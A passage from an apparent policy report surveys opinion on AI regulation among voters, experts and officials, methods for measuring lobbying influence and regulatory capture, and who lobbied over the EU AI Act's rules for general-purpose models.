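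In a YouGov survey of 108 British members of parliament, described in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Only 6% of MPs trusted existing regulators to have the necessary skills or expertise, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The British public had similar doubts that year. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a poll in which 66% thought government regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

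The clearest evidence of the European Parliament's views is its March 2024 vote to adopt the AI Act, by 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions. That margin rules out broad opposition among members to regulating AI, but the final text was a compromise, so the vote doesn't show how strict a law each member would have preferred.

### What politicians think voters want

To follow public opinion, politicians have to know what it is. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) tested whether they do, using surveys of 3,765 American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. The researchers asked them what share of people in their districts would agree with statements on issues such as same-sex marriage, health care and gun control. Few districts have polls of their own, so the researchers estimated the true figures by combining large national surveys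 with data on each district's population.

Politicians from both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. Republicans made larger errors, which exceeded 20 percentage points on some issues. Even when a Republican and a Democrat described the same district, the Republican tended to think it more conservative. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this is partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones.

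*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found similar mistakes in Congress. About 100 senior aides surveyed in 2016 estimated support for five policies in their member's state or district. One was background checks for gun buyers, which about nine in ten Americans supported. On that policy, 92% of the aides guessed too low, and some guessed that as few as one in ten constituents were in favor. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. That doesn't prove that the groups misled them, since aides may choose sources that fit what they already believe. Aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own opinions.

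There seems to be no comparable study for AI, although one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask aides what share of their constituents would oppose a local data centre or support mandatory safety tests, then compare the guesses with estimates for each district. If aides made the same kind of error as in 2016, they would underestimate support for regulation. But guns and health care had divided the parties for decades, which gave politicians firm and sometimes outdated ideas of what each side's voters believe. They may have few such ideas about AI and make larger errors in both directions.

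The closest result for AI is about experts' beliefs about what people do, not officials' beliefs about what people want. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults said they did. Some of this gap may exist because people don't always notice when they are using AI. It still suggests that experts would be unwise to judge other people's experience of AI by their own, and the same is probably true of young aides in Washington.

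### Do elites oppose regulation?

The percentages below show which side each group leans towards, but they aren't a ranking, because researchers asked the groups different questions at different times.

| Group | Choice | For regulation | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, summer 2026 | Government has done too little or too much | 68% | 8% |
| AI experts, 2024 | Government won't go far enough or will go too far | 56% | At most 23% |
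| Local officials, 2022–23 | Government should or shouldn't regulate AI | 64% | 16% |
| Democratic congressional aides | Government or private industry first | 96% | 4% |
| Republican congressional aides | Government or private industry first | 77% | 23% |

On the general question of whether to regulate AI, experts and officials tend to be in favour, as the public is. Republican aides, the least enthusiastic officials in the table, were about as favourable as ordinary voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters who took a side preferred government-led to company-led standards by 72% to 28%.

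The claim fits the Tech Right's investors and some executives much better. But the heads of AI companies publicly disagree about regulation, and the few who publish manifestos are a poor sample of executives.

Aides may be more supportive of preemption than voters are. While 37% of the aides wanted federal regulation only, 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Part of that difference could come from the wording, because the institute let voters choose state laws as a stopgap until Congress acts, and HillFaith lists no such option for the aides. And when senators voted on a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, all but one rejected it.

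Experts and the public differ most in how they expect AI to turn out, which could matter once regulation has visible drawbacks. If a proposed rule would delay AI tools in hospitals, experts may see a bigger loss than the public would, because 84% of experts expect AI to improve medical care, compared with 44% of the public. Officials might split over the same rule for other reasons, such as its effect on a local employer. None of these surveys included a question about this kind of tradeoff.

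## How do researchers measure influence on policy?

Surveys can show that officials and the public agree about AI regulation, but not whether anyone's efforts changed a particular law. To measure a group's influence, researchers would have to compare the law that passed with the one that would have passed without the group's involvement. They cannot observe this second law, which they call the counterfactual.

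It helps to imagine policies on a line that runs from lax to strict. Call the policy a group wants most g, the actual outcome o, and the outcome without the group's efforts c. The group's influence is how much closer to its ideal it brought the outcome:

influence = |c − g| − |o − g|

The vertical bars mean the distance between two points, whichever is higher. A result of zero means the group made no difference. A negative result means it made things worse for itself, as when a clumsy campaign turns legislators against a cause. Researchers can find o by reading the law and can estimate g reasonably well by asking the group or reading what it publishes, but they can only infer c.

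Suppose 0 on the line means no rules on AI and 100 means strict licensing, under which no company may train or sell a model without a permit. A proposal starts at 60, and the final law is at 40. A trade association wanted 40, and an advocacy group wanted 90.

The association got exactly what it wanted, but its influence was zero if legislators would have settled on 40 anyway, perhaps to win over colleagues who worried about the cost. The advocacy group may have had some influence, even though the law ended up 50 points from its position and the proposal had been only 30 points away. If the law would have ended at 30 without the group's campaign, because another lobby was pushing for no rules at all, then the group's influence was |30 − 90| − |40 − 90| = 60 − 50 = 10 points.

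| Group | Wanted | Distance from the law | Change since the proposal | Law without the group | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | 40 | 0 | 20 points closer | 40 | 0 |
| Advocacy group | 90 | 50 | 20 points further away | 30 | 10 |

Somebody who knew everything in this table except the last two columns would probably rank the groups the wrong way round.

### Three ways of estimating influence

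*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the three main approaches: process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. The problems with measuring influence in the EU also arise elsewhere.

Researchers who use process tracing reconstruct a decision step by step. They find out what a group wanted and did, whom it met, how officials responded, how closely the result matched the group's wishes, and whether the group said it was satisfied. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of business leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty that prepared the way for the EU's single market. She cited the club's access to decision-makers, the timing, and the club's ideas that reappeared in their decisions.

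Process tracing lets a researcher study one decision in enough detail to weigh rival explanations and press interviewees on the weak points in their stories. Its typical error is to underestimate influence when evidence is missing. If a lobbyist and a minister met in private and neither kept notes, a strict researcher may conclude that the lobbyist had no influence. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit, and officials like to insist that nobody influenced them. Each case also takes so long that researchers can study only a few, and they tend to choose bitter public fights, which are a poor guide to ordinary decisions.

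Researchers who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much influence a group had. An oil companies' forum opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution, and the EU didn't create one. The forum also wanted decisions moved to the international level, and got that too. A case study still rated the forum as not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. By the formula above, though, the forum's influence depends on whether the EU would have created the fund without the forum's opposition.

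Researchers measure attributed influence by surveying groups about their own influence or one another's, or by questioning informed observers. This is comparatively easy, and respondents can take account of every route by which a group might have made a difference, including private ones. The typical error is to measure reputation instead of influence. A group may exaggerate its role to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence. Informed observers have less reason to distort their answers, but they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

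Experts don't always repeat that belief. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes what policy historians wrote about significant changes in US policy. The number of organisations and lobbyists had grown dramatically since the 1960s, but the historians didn't report that interest groups had influenced a growing share of the changes. The groups they credited were often advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses were much more numerous. Advocacy groups may have been more effective, but histories of significant changes cover reforms that happened, so they tend to miss companies that quietly stop a bill.

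Preference attainment compares the policy outcome with what each group wanted. In the simplest version, a group's score is the distance between its position and the outcome. Researchers can detect influence this way even if all the lobbying was secret, and they can study many decisions at once, so errors in individual cases may cancel out. The method typically overestimates influence because groups get credit for luck. A group may want what legislators already planned to do, or what voters were demanding. In Annenberg's surveys, about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If a legislature acted on that opinion, every group that had campaigned for regulation would score well, including any that had no influence on the decision.

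Some researchers try to get closer to the counterfactual. Schneider and Baltz studied 15 EU legislative proposals in four countries. For each proposal, they compared the responsible ministry's first position with the country's final position and measured how far the position had moved towards each group. According to Dür, their calculation has the same form as the formula above, with the starting position in place of c. It works if the ministry would not otherwise have changed its position. In the worked example, it would wrongly give the association +20 and the advocacy group −20, because the law was going to fall below 60 whatever either of them did.

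Measures of closeness are also biased against groups with extreme aims. On a numerical policy scale, a group that wanted 90 could move a law from 10 to 45 and still appear less successful than a group that wanted 50 and said nothing. In one method, paired comparisons, researchers judge which participant in each pair wanted something closer to the result. When two researchers applied it to the 1992 UN climate convention, the United States scored far below Japan and the EU, and barely ahead of the oil-exporting countries. Dür thinks the method's bias against extreme preferences may explain the low US score.

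These scores also depend on knowing what groups want. A lobbyist may ask for more than she hopes to get, so a result she is happy with can look like a defeat. Groups also care about some issues more than others. A group that wins on a fifth of the issues has done very well if those were the only ones it cared about, even though its score is low.

Because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, Dür recommends combining methods. One existing combination uses a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key participants, and the researcher's reconstruction of events. Combining methods takes more work, so researchers usually study fewer cases, and they still have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree.

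### What all three approaches can miss

A group may have the most influence when it keeps an issue from coming up at all. If companies persuade a minister not to propose a licensing law, researchers have no bill to trace or outcome to score, and the case will be missing from the databases of proposals they often use to choose what to study. Groups can also get what they want before a proposal is published. Dür imagines a researcher who sees an EU directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they may have had no reason to lobby because the European Commission had already written what they wanted into its proposal. Officials sometimes avoid proposals that a group would oppose, even when no one has asked them to. The Commission probably considers how farmers will react before it suggests any reform of agricultural policy, so farm lobbies can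 have influence even when they do nothing.

Opposing lobbies can hide each other's influence. In the worked example, suppose that the law would also have ended at 40 if neither the advocacy group nor the lobby that wanted no rules had campaigned, at 30 if only the lobby had, and at 50 if only the advocacy group had. Each had 10 points of influence, but their effects cancelled out. A researcher who compared the actual law with a world without lobbying would conclude that both had wasted their money, even though the law would have moved 10 points toward the other side if either had stopped alone.

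Hall and Miler (2021), building on earlier work by Hall and Deardorff, argue that lobbyists often "subsidize" legislators who already share their views rather than trying to change opponents' minds. Challenging a government agency's decision takes time and expertise and brings a legislator little reward, so many who would like to do it never do. A lobbyist can make it easier by supplying the research, and the agency may then back down for fear of an investigation. Researchers who looked only for changes in legislators' opinions would miss this kind of influence.

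Groups can also gain influence indirectly, by trying to shift public opinion or by helping sympathetic people into office. If a super PAC helps elect a candidate who already opposes AI rules, her position won't change after the election, so a measure of how far lobbyists moved it will show zero. Companies can also have influence because officials fear they will invest elsewhere, even if no company threatens to. Preference attainment may register the effect of that fear, but it can't identify the cause.

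### Comparing public comments with final rules

US agencies give researchers unusually good material. Before an agency adopts a binding rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them. Researchers can therefore compare the proposed rule with the final one and read what each group asked for in between.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little evidence of such a bias.

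However, the proposal is only a stand-in for the counterfactual. An agency may revise a rule because its own engineers found a mistake, because of a lawsuit, or because the White House objected. If business groups happened to ask for the same revision, they will appear to have caused it.

An agency's written response to comments is an even weaker guide to influence. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, and separated the comments that agencies acknowledged from those that came with a change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no such change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping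 their freedom to decide. Counting citations would therefore mean mistaking a legal precaution for influence. But unchanged text doesn't always mean that a commenter failed, since a group that wrote to defend the proposal gets what it wants when the agency leaves it alone.

Agencies also grant small requests more readily than large ones. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that comments asking only for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, significantly more often than comments on the substance of a rule.

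A long rule may contain hundreds of duties, and a group may care about only one of them. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey therefore argues that researchers should compare individual obligations, the clauses that set out what a regulated company must, may or must not do.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied public comments on rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They chose 36 rulemakings and about 70,000 comments for close study from a collection of 786,197 comments sent between 2010 and 2022. They used a language model to help extract the obligations from each proposal and final rule and match comments to the obligations they addressed. They then checked whether each proposed obligation had survived, changed or disappeared in the final rule. Of the 36 rulemakings, 29 yielded a total of 12,243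 proposed obligations.

The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Part of the overall gap probably arises because some rulemakings both attract more comments and change more throughout, rather than because the comments influenced the EPA. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the obligations, and most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

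Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to how often the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter, and some obligations had both. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that the EPA doesn't simply add up opinions. But the figures measure how often obligations changed, not in whose favour. The EPA could have followed the comments closely, weakening every obligation that people opposed and strengthening every one they supported, and the two revision rates would still have been equal.

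Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because some people and organisations are better able to find the obligation that matters and write something useful about it. This is plausible, but their evidence is fragile. The government's website had removed the names of organisations, so they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations supplied most of the comments on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few for a useful comparison. Their results also don't rule out that the EPA treats organisations and individuals differently within the same rulemaking.

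Researchers also have to decide how many participants a thousand identical letters represent. In Fan and Yao's study, about a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to clusters of near-identical form letters, but counting each cluster once didn't weaken the link between comments and revisions. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, uses a larger unit, the lobbying coalition. The researcher took a random sample of rules and checked by hand whether each coalition got the policy it sought.

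The European Union offers a better estimate of the counterfactual. For many of its more technical regulations, the Commission publishes a complete draft that its officials have already approved, then takes comments for four weeks. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) treated that draft as the text that would have become law without the comments. Logeart collected 482 drafts and looked for changes that matched what commenters had asked for. Among similar comments on the same regulation, those from organisations that had met senior Commission officials were 25% more likely to succeed.

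This suggests that access helps, although organisations that get meetings may differ from the others in ways Logeart couldn't measure. The draft may also reflect lobbying before the Commission published it. Only 14% of the organisations that had meetings also wrote comments, so her figures don't measure what most of them achieved.

In the United States, too, groups can lobby outside the comment process, including while the White House's budget office reviews rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the office reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Some rules skip public comment altogether. In the Trump administration's first six months, six science agencies issued about 600 final rules, 182 of them without public comment,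 according to Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

### When software reads the texts

Researchers increasingly use software to classify comments because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them. Fan and Yao found serious mistakes in one of their own tools, which compared the old and new wording of each obligation to separate editorial changes from substantive ones. To test it, they separately classified 150 pairs of obligations without seeing the software's answers, asking whether a company would have to behave differently under the new wording. They agreed with each other on 96% of the pairs, but their answers on whether a change was editorial or substantive matched the software's only slightly more often than chance would predict.

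Correcting the labels cut the number of heavily discussed obligations with only editorial changes from 58 to 15. A tool that compares wording can mistake a substantive change for an editorial one. If an agency changes "30 days" to "90 days", for example, the sentence is almost identical, but companies gain two months.

The results also depended heavily on where the tool could look for a match. It classified 27% of obligations as substantively modified when it could search the whole final rule, but 62% when it could search only the same section. The EPA often renumbers sections, so many of those apparent changes were obligations that had only moved.

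A language model handles paraphrase better than a tool that compares wording, but its ratings can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) showed this with submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation in 2020 and 2021. In 348 cases, a stakeholder had both written a text and answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions). The researchers had a language model rate each text from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects, and repeated the exercise five times.

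The five sets of ratings were almost identical, with agreement above 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But their correlations with the same stakeholders' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Much of the problem probably came from the prompt, which asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. A company can write three pages about safety because regulators expect it to, without being very worried. Human checkers might not have noticed the problem, because anyone who followed the same prompt would have made the same mistake. A blind check like Fan and Yao's can show whether software answers a question correctly, but not whether the researcher chose the right question.

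The mismatch also differed by type of stakeholder. Business associations appeared more concerned in their texts than in the survey, by about one standard deviation, while public authorities appeared less concerned. A researcher who took the ratings as a sign of how strict a law each group wanted might therefore overestimate how strict a law business associations wanted, and conclude that they had won if the law turned out strict. The survey is an imperfect measure too, because its answers came from the same published consultation and respondents also had reasons to choose them carefully.

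### Proving regulatory capture

People who allege regulatory capture claim both that someone influenced policy and that the result was bad for the public. In the argument about AI, both sides make this accusation. David Sacks accused Anthropic, which calls for mandatory safety testing, of pursuing regulatory capture, while critics of the industry fear that companies will get safety rules weakened.

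Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, have a definition that covers both. Older theories of capture were mainly about rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In either case, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should:

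- say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that somebody could prove them wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Many accusations include no evidence of what the industry intended or did. They show only that a company had a motive or that it benefited, and almost any rule benefits some company. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim's son arguing with him a few days before the murder. The police should investigate the son, but a court couldn't convict him on that evidence.

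An 1892 letter often quoted as evidence that railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission has the same weakness, because it shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law under which the commission regulated railroads. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would see things as the railroads did.

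Statistical studies have a similar problem. In "Detecting and Measuring Capture", a chapter of the same book, Carpenter argues that few of the studies that find a match between decisions and an industry's wishes can rule out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

New York's RAISE Act shows how hard the standard is to meet. The final law omits the original bill's ban on releasing unsafe models. A critic could easily show that the text changed, but to call the change capture, she would have to argue that the public would have been better off with the ban. The governor's defenders could reply that the ban was too vague. The critic would also need evidence that AI companies worked to remove the ban, and that Governor Hochul dropped it because of them rather than to match California's law. Even that evidence would cover only one decision, and the definition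 requires a pattern.

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach considers the standard exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to establish. Carpenter and Moss concede that capture is hard to prove even in their best example, the board that once decided which American airlines could enter the market. Wallach also points out that some of the book's contributors use looser standards. Susan Webb Yackee, co-author of the 2006 study of comments, inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation mainly from industry's heavy involvement and consistent influence, without saying what the public interest required. Wallach notes that her data would look the same if business had won the arguments fairly.

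The right response to proven capture depends on how strong it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing the regulation, and weak if the regulation is still better than none. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. An AI safety law could still be worth keeping even if AI companies, against the public interest, got its deadline for reporting incidents extended from three days to fifteen.

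## Who is heard when AI rules are written?

Most research on AI policymaking counts who wrote to governments, met officials or testified, or asks insiders which tactics matter. It does not measure influence itself. In these counts, businesses are one of several groups that respond to open consultations, but they meet officials privately far more often than any other group.

### Open consultations

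In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission published a White Paper on regulating AI and invited comments from anyone. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) used the responses to compare what different organisations wanted. Of the 1,216 responses, they excluded 460 that were anonymous, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Companies and business associations had sent about 40% of the remaining 505.

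Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much six possible problems with AI concerned them, such as danger to people's safety, and how important they considered six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. The estimated averages were:

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
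| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. But their score of 4.18 out of 5 was still far from opposition. Technology companies scored slightly lower than other businesses on the requirements, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

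These scores measure stated preferences, and a company could easily call human oversight very important when nobody asked how much of it the law should require. The written comments show more disagreement. A technology trade association warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", while an NGO for undocumented migrants wanted outside evaluators to check compliance. The consultation also closed more than two years before ChatGPT came out. In June 2023, after the Parliament had adopted its position on the Act, about 150 executives signed a letter asking for looser rules.

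How a government runs a consultation affects who responds. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared consultations on AI in three countries and found very different mixes of respondents, which it attributes to outreach, the design of each consultation and local worries about AI. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and non-profits 14%.

US federal agencies collect comments in dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets related to AI. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, as well as near-duplicates, supplementary attachments and files with little readable text, which left 2,664, about a fifth of the original set.

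Individuals had written at least 8,327 of the discarded comments, or 61% of all those collected. Most of the other short ones were form letters. One pair of near-duplicates came from an artist in the animation industry and a small-business owner, who both complained that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. After the filtering, businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments (27%). Which group appears largest therefore depends on whether the discarded comments are counted.

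The filter makes sense for a study of citations, because short comments rarely have much substance and earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on rules. But the remaining comments are a poor guide to who tried to influence the rules. If agencies tend to ignore short comments from individuals, the filter removed the comments of most of the people they ignored.

In the comments that remained, businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of that length from universities and civil society organisations had more than twice as many, and those from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which an industry gains control over decisions through the volume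 and complexity of the information it submits. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies do this through public comments alone.

Separating firms from their trade associations understates how much the business side cites legal sources. The associations cited them at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may leave that work to them.

Tran and colleagues go beyond their data when they describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" and businesses as "issue advocates". They didn't examine how commenters used their sources, and a comment that cites many sources can still be one-sided. Organisations of every type often cited their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of these self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

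Citations measure the information commenters supply, not what officials do with it. An agency could ignore a university's forty references and act on one unsourced sentence from a chipmaker about what its chips can't do. In a survey by Topazian and colleagues, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued data and technical recommendations, so good evidence may well help. But many of the AI dockets never led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments.

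### Meetings and hearings

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted who met EU politicians and officials about AI while they were negotiating the Act. According to the group's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of the European Parliament registered 277 such meetings in 2023 up to 12 October, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials reported 97, of which 84 were with business, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group's press release (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) gave the business shares as 66% and 86%, though they round to 67% and 87%.

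The group campaigns for a cause, but it explains its method, and others can check its figures for the Parliament against the published records. It counted a meeting if the title or a related field mentioned AI. The count therefore includes meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act, although the press release describes them all as meetings on the Act. The count also misses meetings with vaguer titles and any that a member never registered.

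The Commission figure changed when Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the business share of senior officials' AI meetings in 2023 at 78%. Either the group had reclassified some earlier meetings, or officials met civil society groups or academics at least ten more times late in the year. The first count had included only 13 such meetings. The 78% figure is the better one to quote because it appears to cover the whole year.

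Both figures measure access. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had given her a presentation on ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft staff had pushed for voluntary commitments. Such meetings count the same whether or not they change a politician's mind, and officials have good reason to question companies they are about to regulate. Still, Logeart found that organisations with senior meetings had more success with their written comments, which suggests that meetings are worth having. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together.

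Business accounted for 56% of the Parliament's AI meetings from 2019 to 2022 and 67% in 2023, when general-purpose models became a major point of dispute. The increase is more informative than the share itself, because a fair share is hard to define when companies have to comply with the Act and most NGOs don't.

Newer numbers don't show whether the imbalance has grown. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025. These meetings weren't limited to AI, and there is no matching figure for other groups.

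In the United States, a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and says that ten of sixteen came from it. But her own list has 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them only as industry and three as industry plus one other category, and she describes two more as formerly in industry. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether those last five are included.

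Readers also can't tell from the label what a witness wanted. Leach counts Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as part academic and part industry, but he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Three of the eight industry witnesses ran small companies and came to discuss election deepfakes, and their commercial interests are quite different from Microsoft's.

Leach focuses mainly on ideas, and argues that senators took up three beliefs that industry witnesses had promoted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies advance American values. In one example that supports her argument well, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses"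 without that qualification.

In another example, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first hearing, so he didn't get it from Dally's testimony. The highest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had also signed the pause letter. Leach's method can show that senators and executives used similar language, but not who persuaded whom.

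The table below compares the business share in each venue.

| Venue | Who counts as business | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Australian consultation | Firms | 24% |
| US dockets, after filtering | Firms, without trade associations | 27% |
| EU consultation, 2020 | Companies and business associations in the EU | 40% |
| Senate hearings, 2023–24 | Technology industry | 38–62% |
| Members of the European Parliament, 2023 | Companies and trade associations | 67% |
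| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | Corporate interests | 78% |

Business tends to make up a larger share of participants in meetings, which an official has to agree to, than in consultations where anyone can send a comment. The definitions differ too much for exact comparisons, but counting more individuals would strengthen the pattern. For example, if Tallberg and colleagues had included the 132 private citizens, the business share of the EU consultation would have fallen to 32%.

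### How the EU's rules for general-purpose models changed

To learn whether access affected a rule, researchers have to follow the rule through its drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups did this for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Their work resembles process tracing, although they aimed to expose corporate lobbying rather than to test whether it had an effect.

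The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to how people use it and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory early in 2023, credited a "lobby blitz" with getting both the Parliament and the Council of national ministers to postpone a decision on such models. But by March, the Parliament's two lead negotiators had proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight.

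In June 2023 the Parliament settled on milder rules for developers of "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models on which others can build. These developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, but their models wouldn't automatically count as high-risk. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

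Companies then turned to national governments. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show what they asked for. Microsoft wanted to remove the law's references to independent experts and exempt models that weren't on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Meta sent 134 pages with the three institutions' texts side by side and its own wording in a fourth column.

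According to Corporate Europe Observatory, however, two European start-ups were decisive. Mistral, a French company with 22 employees, had hired Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, as its main lobbyist. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce something based on it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times in about six months. It argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models, and the German government took up the argument.

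France, Germany and Italy then pressed for lighter rules. By the campaigners' account, the deal reached in December 2023 dropped most of the Parliament's binding obligations. It kept transparency rules for general-purpose models and set stricter duties only for those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

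This account has much of the evidence a process-tracer looks for: the companies had access at the right time, governments repeated their arguments, the text moved their way, and they were satisfied with the result. But it does much less to rule out other explanations. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the media coverage. Ministers who wanted a national AI industry might have opposed strict rules without any lobbying. In that case, Mistral and Aleph Alpha mattered because they existed, and their dinners and meetings added little. The US government was also pushing in a similar direction, suggesting that the experts who checked foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

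Whether the companies won also depends on which earlier text the final rules are compared with. The final rules suited the companies better than the Parliament's text of June 2023 but less well than the Commission's proposal of 2021, because they regulated models as well as uses. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all wanted the law to concentrate on uses, but ChatGPT's release had changed what legislators thought they needed to regulate. The companies probably weakened rules they could no longer prevent, but nobody has established by how much.

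Lobbying continued after the deal. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* describes a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group. The two groups claim that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code of practice, which guides developers of general-purpose models on how to comply with the Act.

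In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) also compared companies' lobbying positions with the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens several digital laws, including the AI Act. Such a comparison measures preference attainment, so it can't show whether the Commission needed persuading. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had openly advocated deregulation in October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trinity research warns of Big AI's threat to rule of law*. Critics may see her position as proof of earlier lobbying, but she may also have believed deregulation would help European companies compete.

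### What insiders and journalists see

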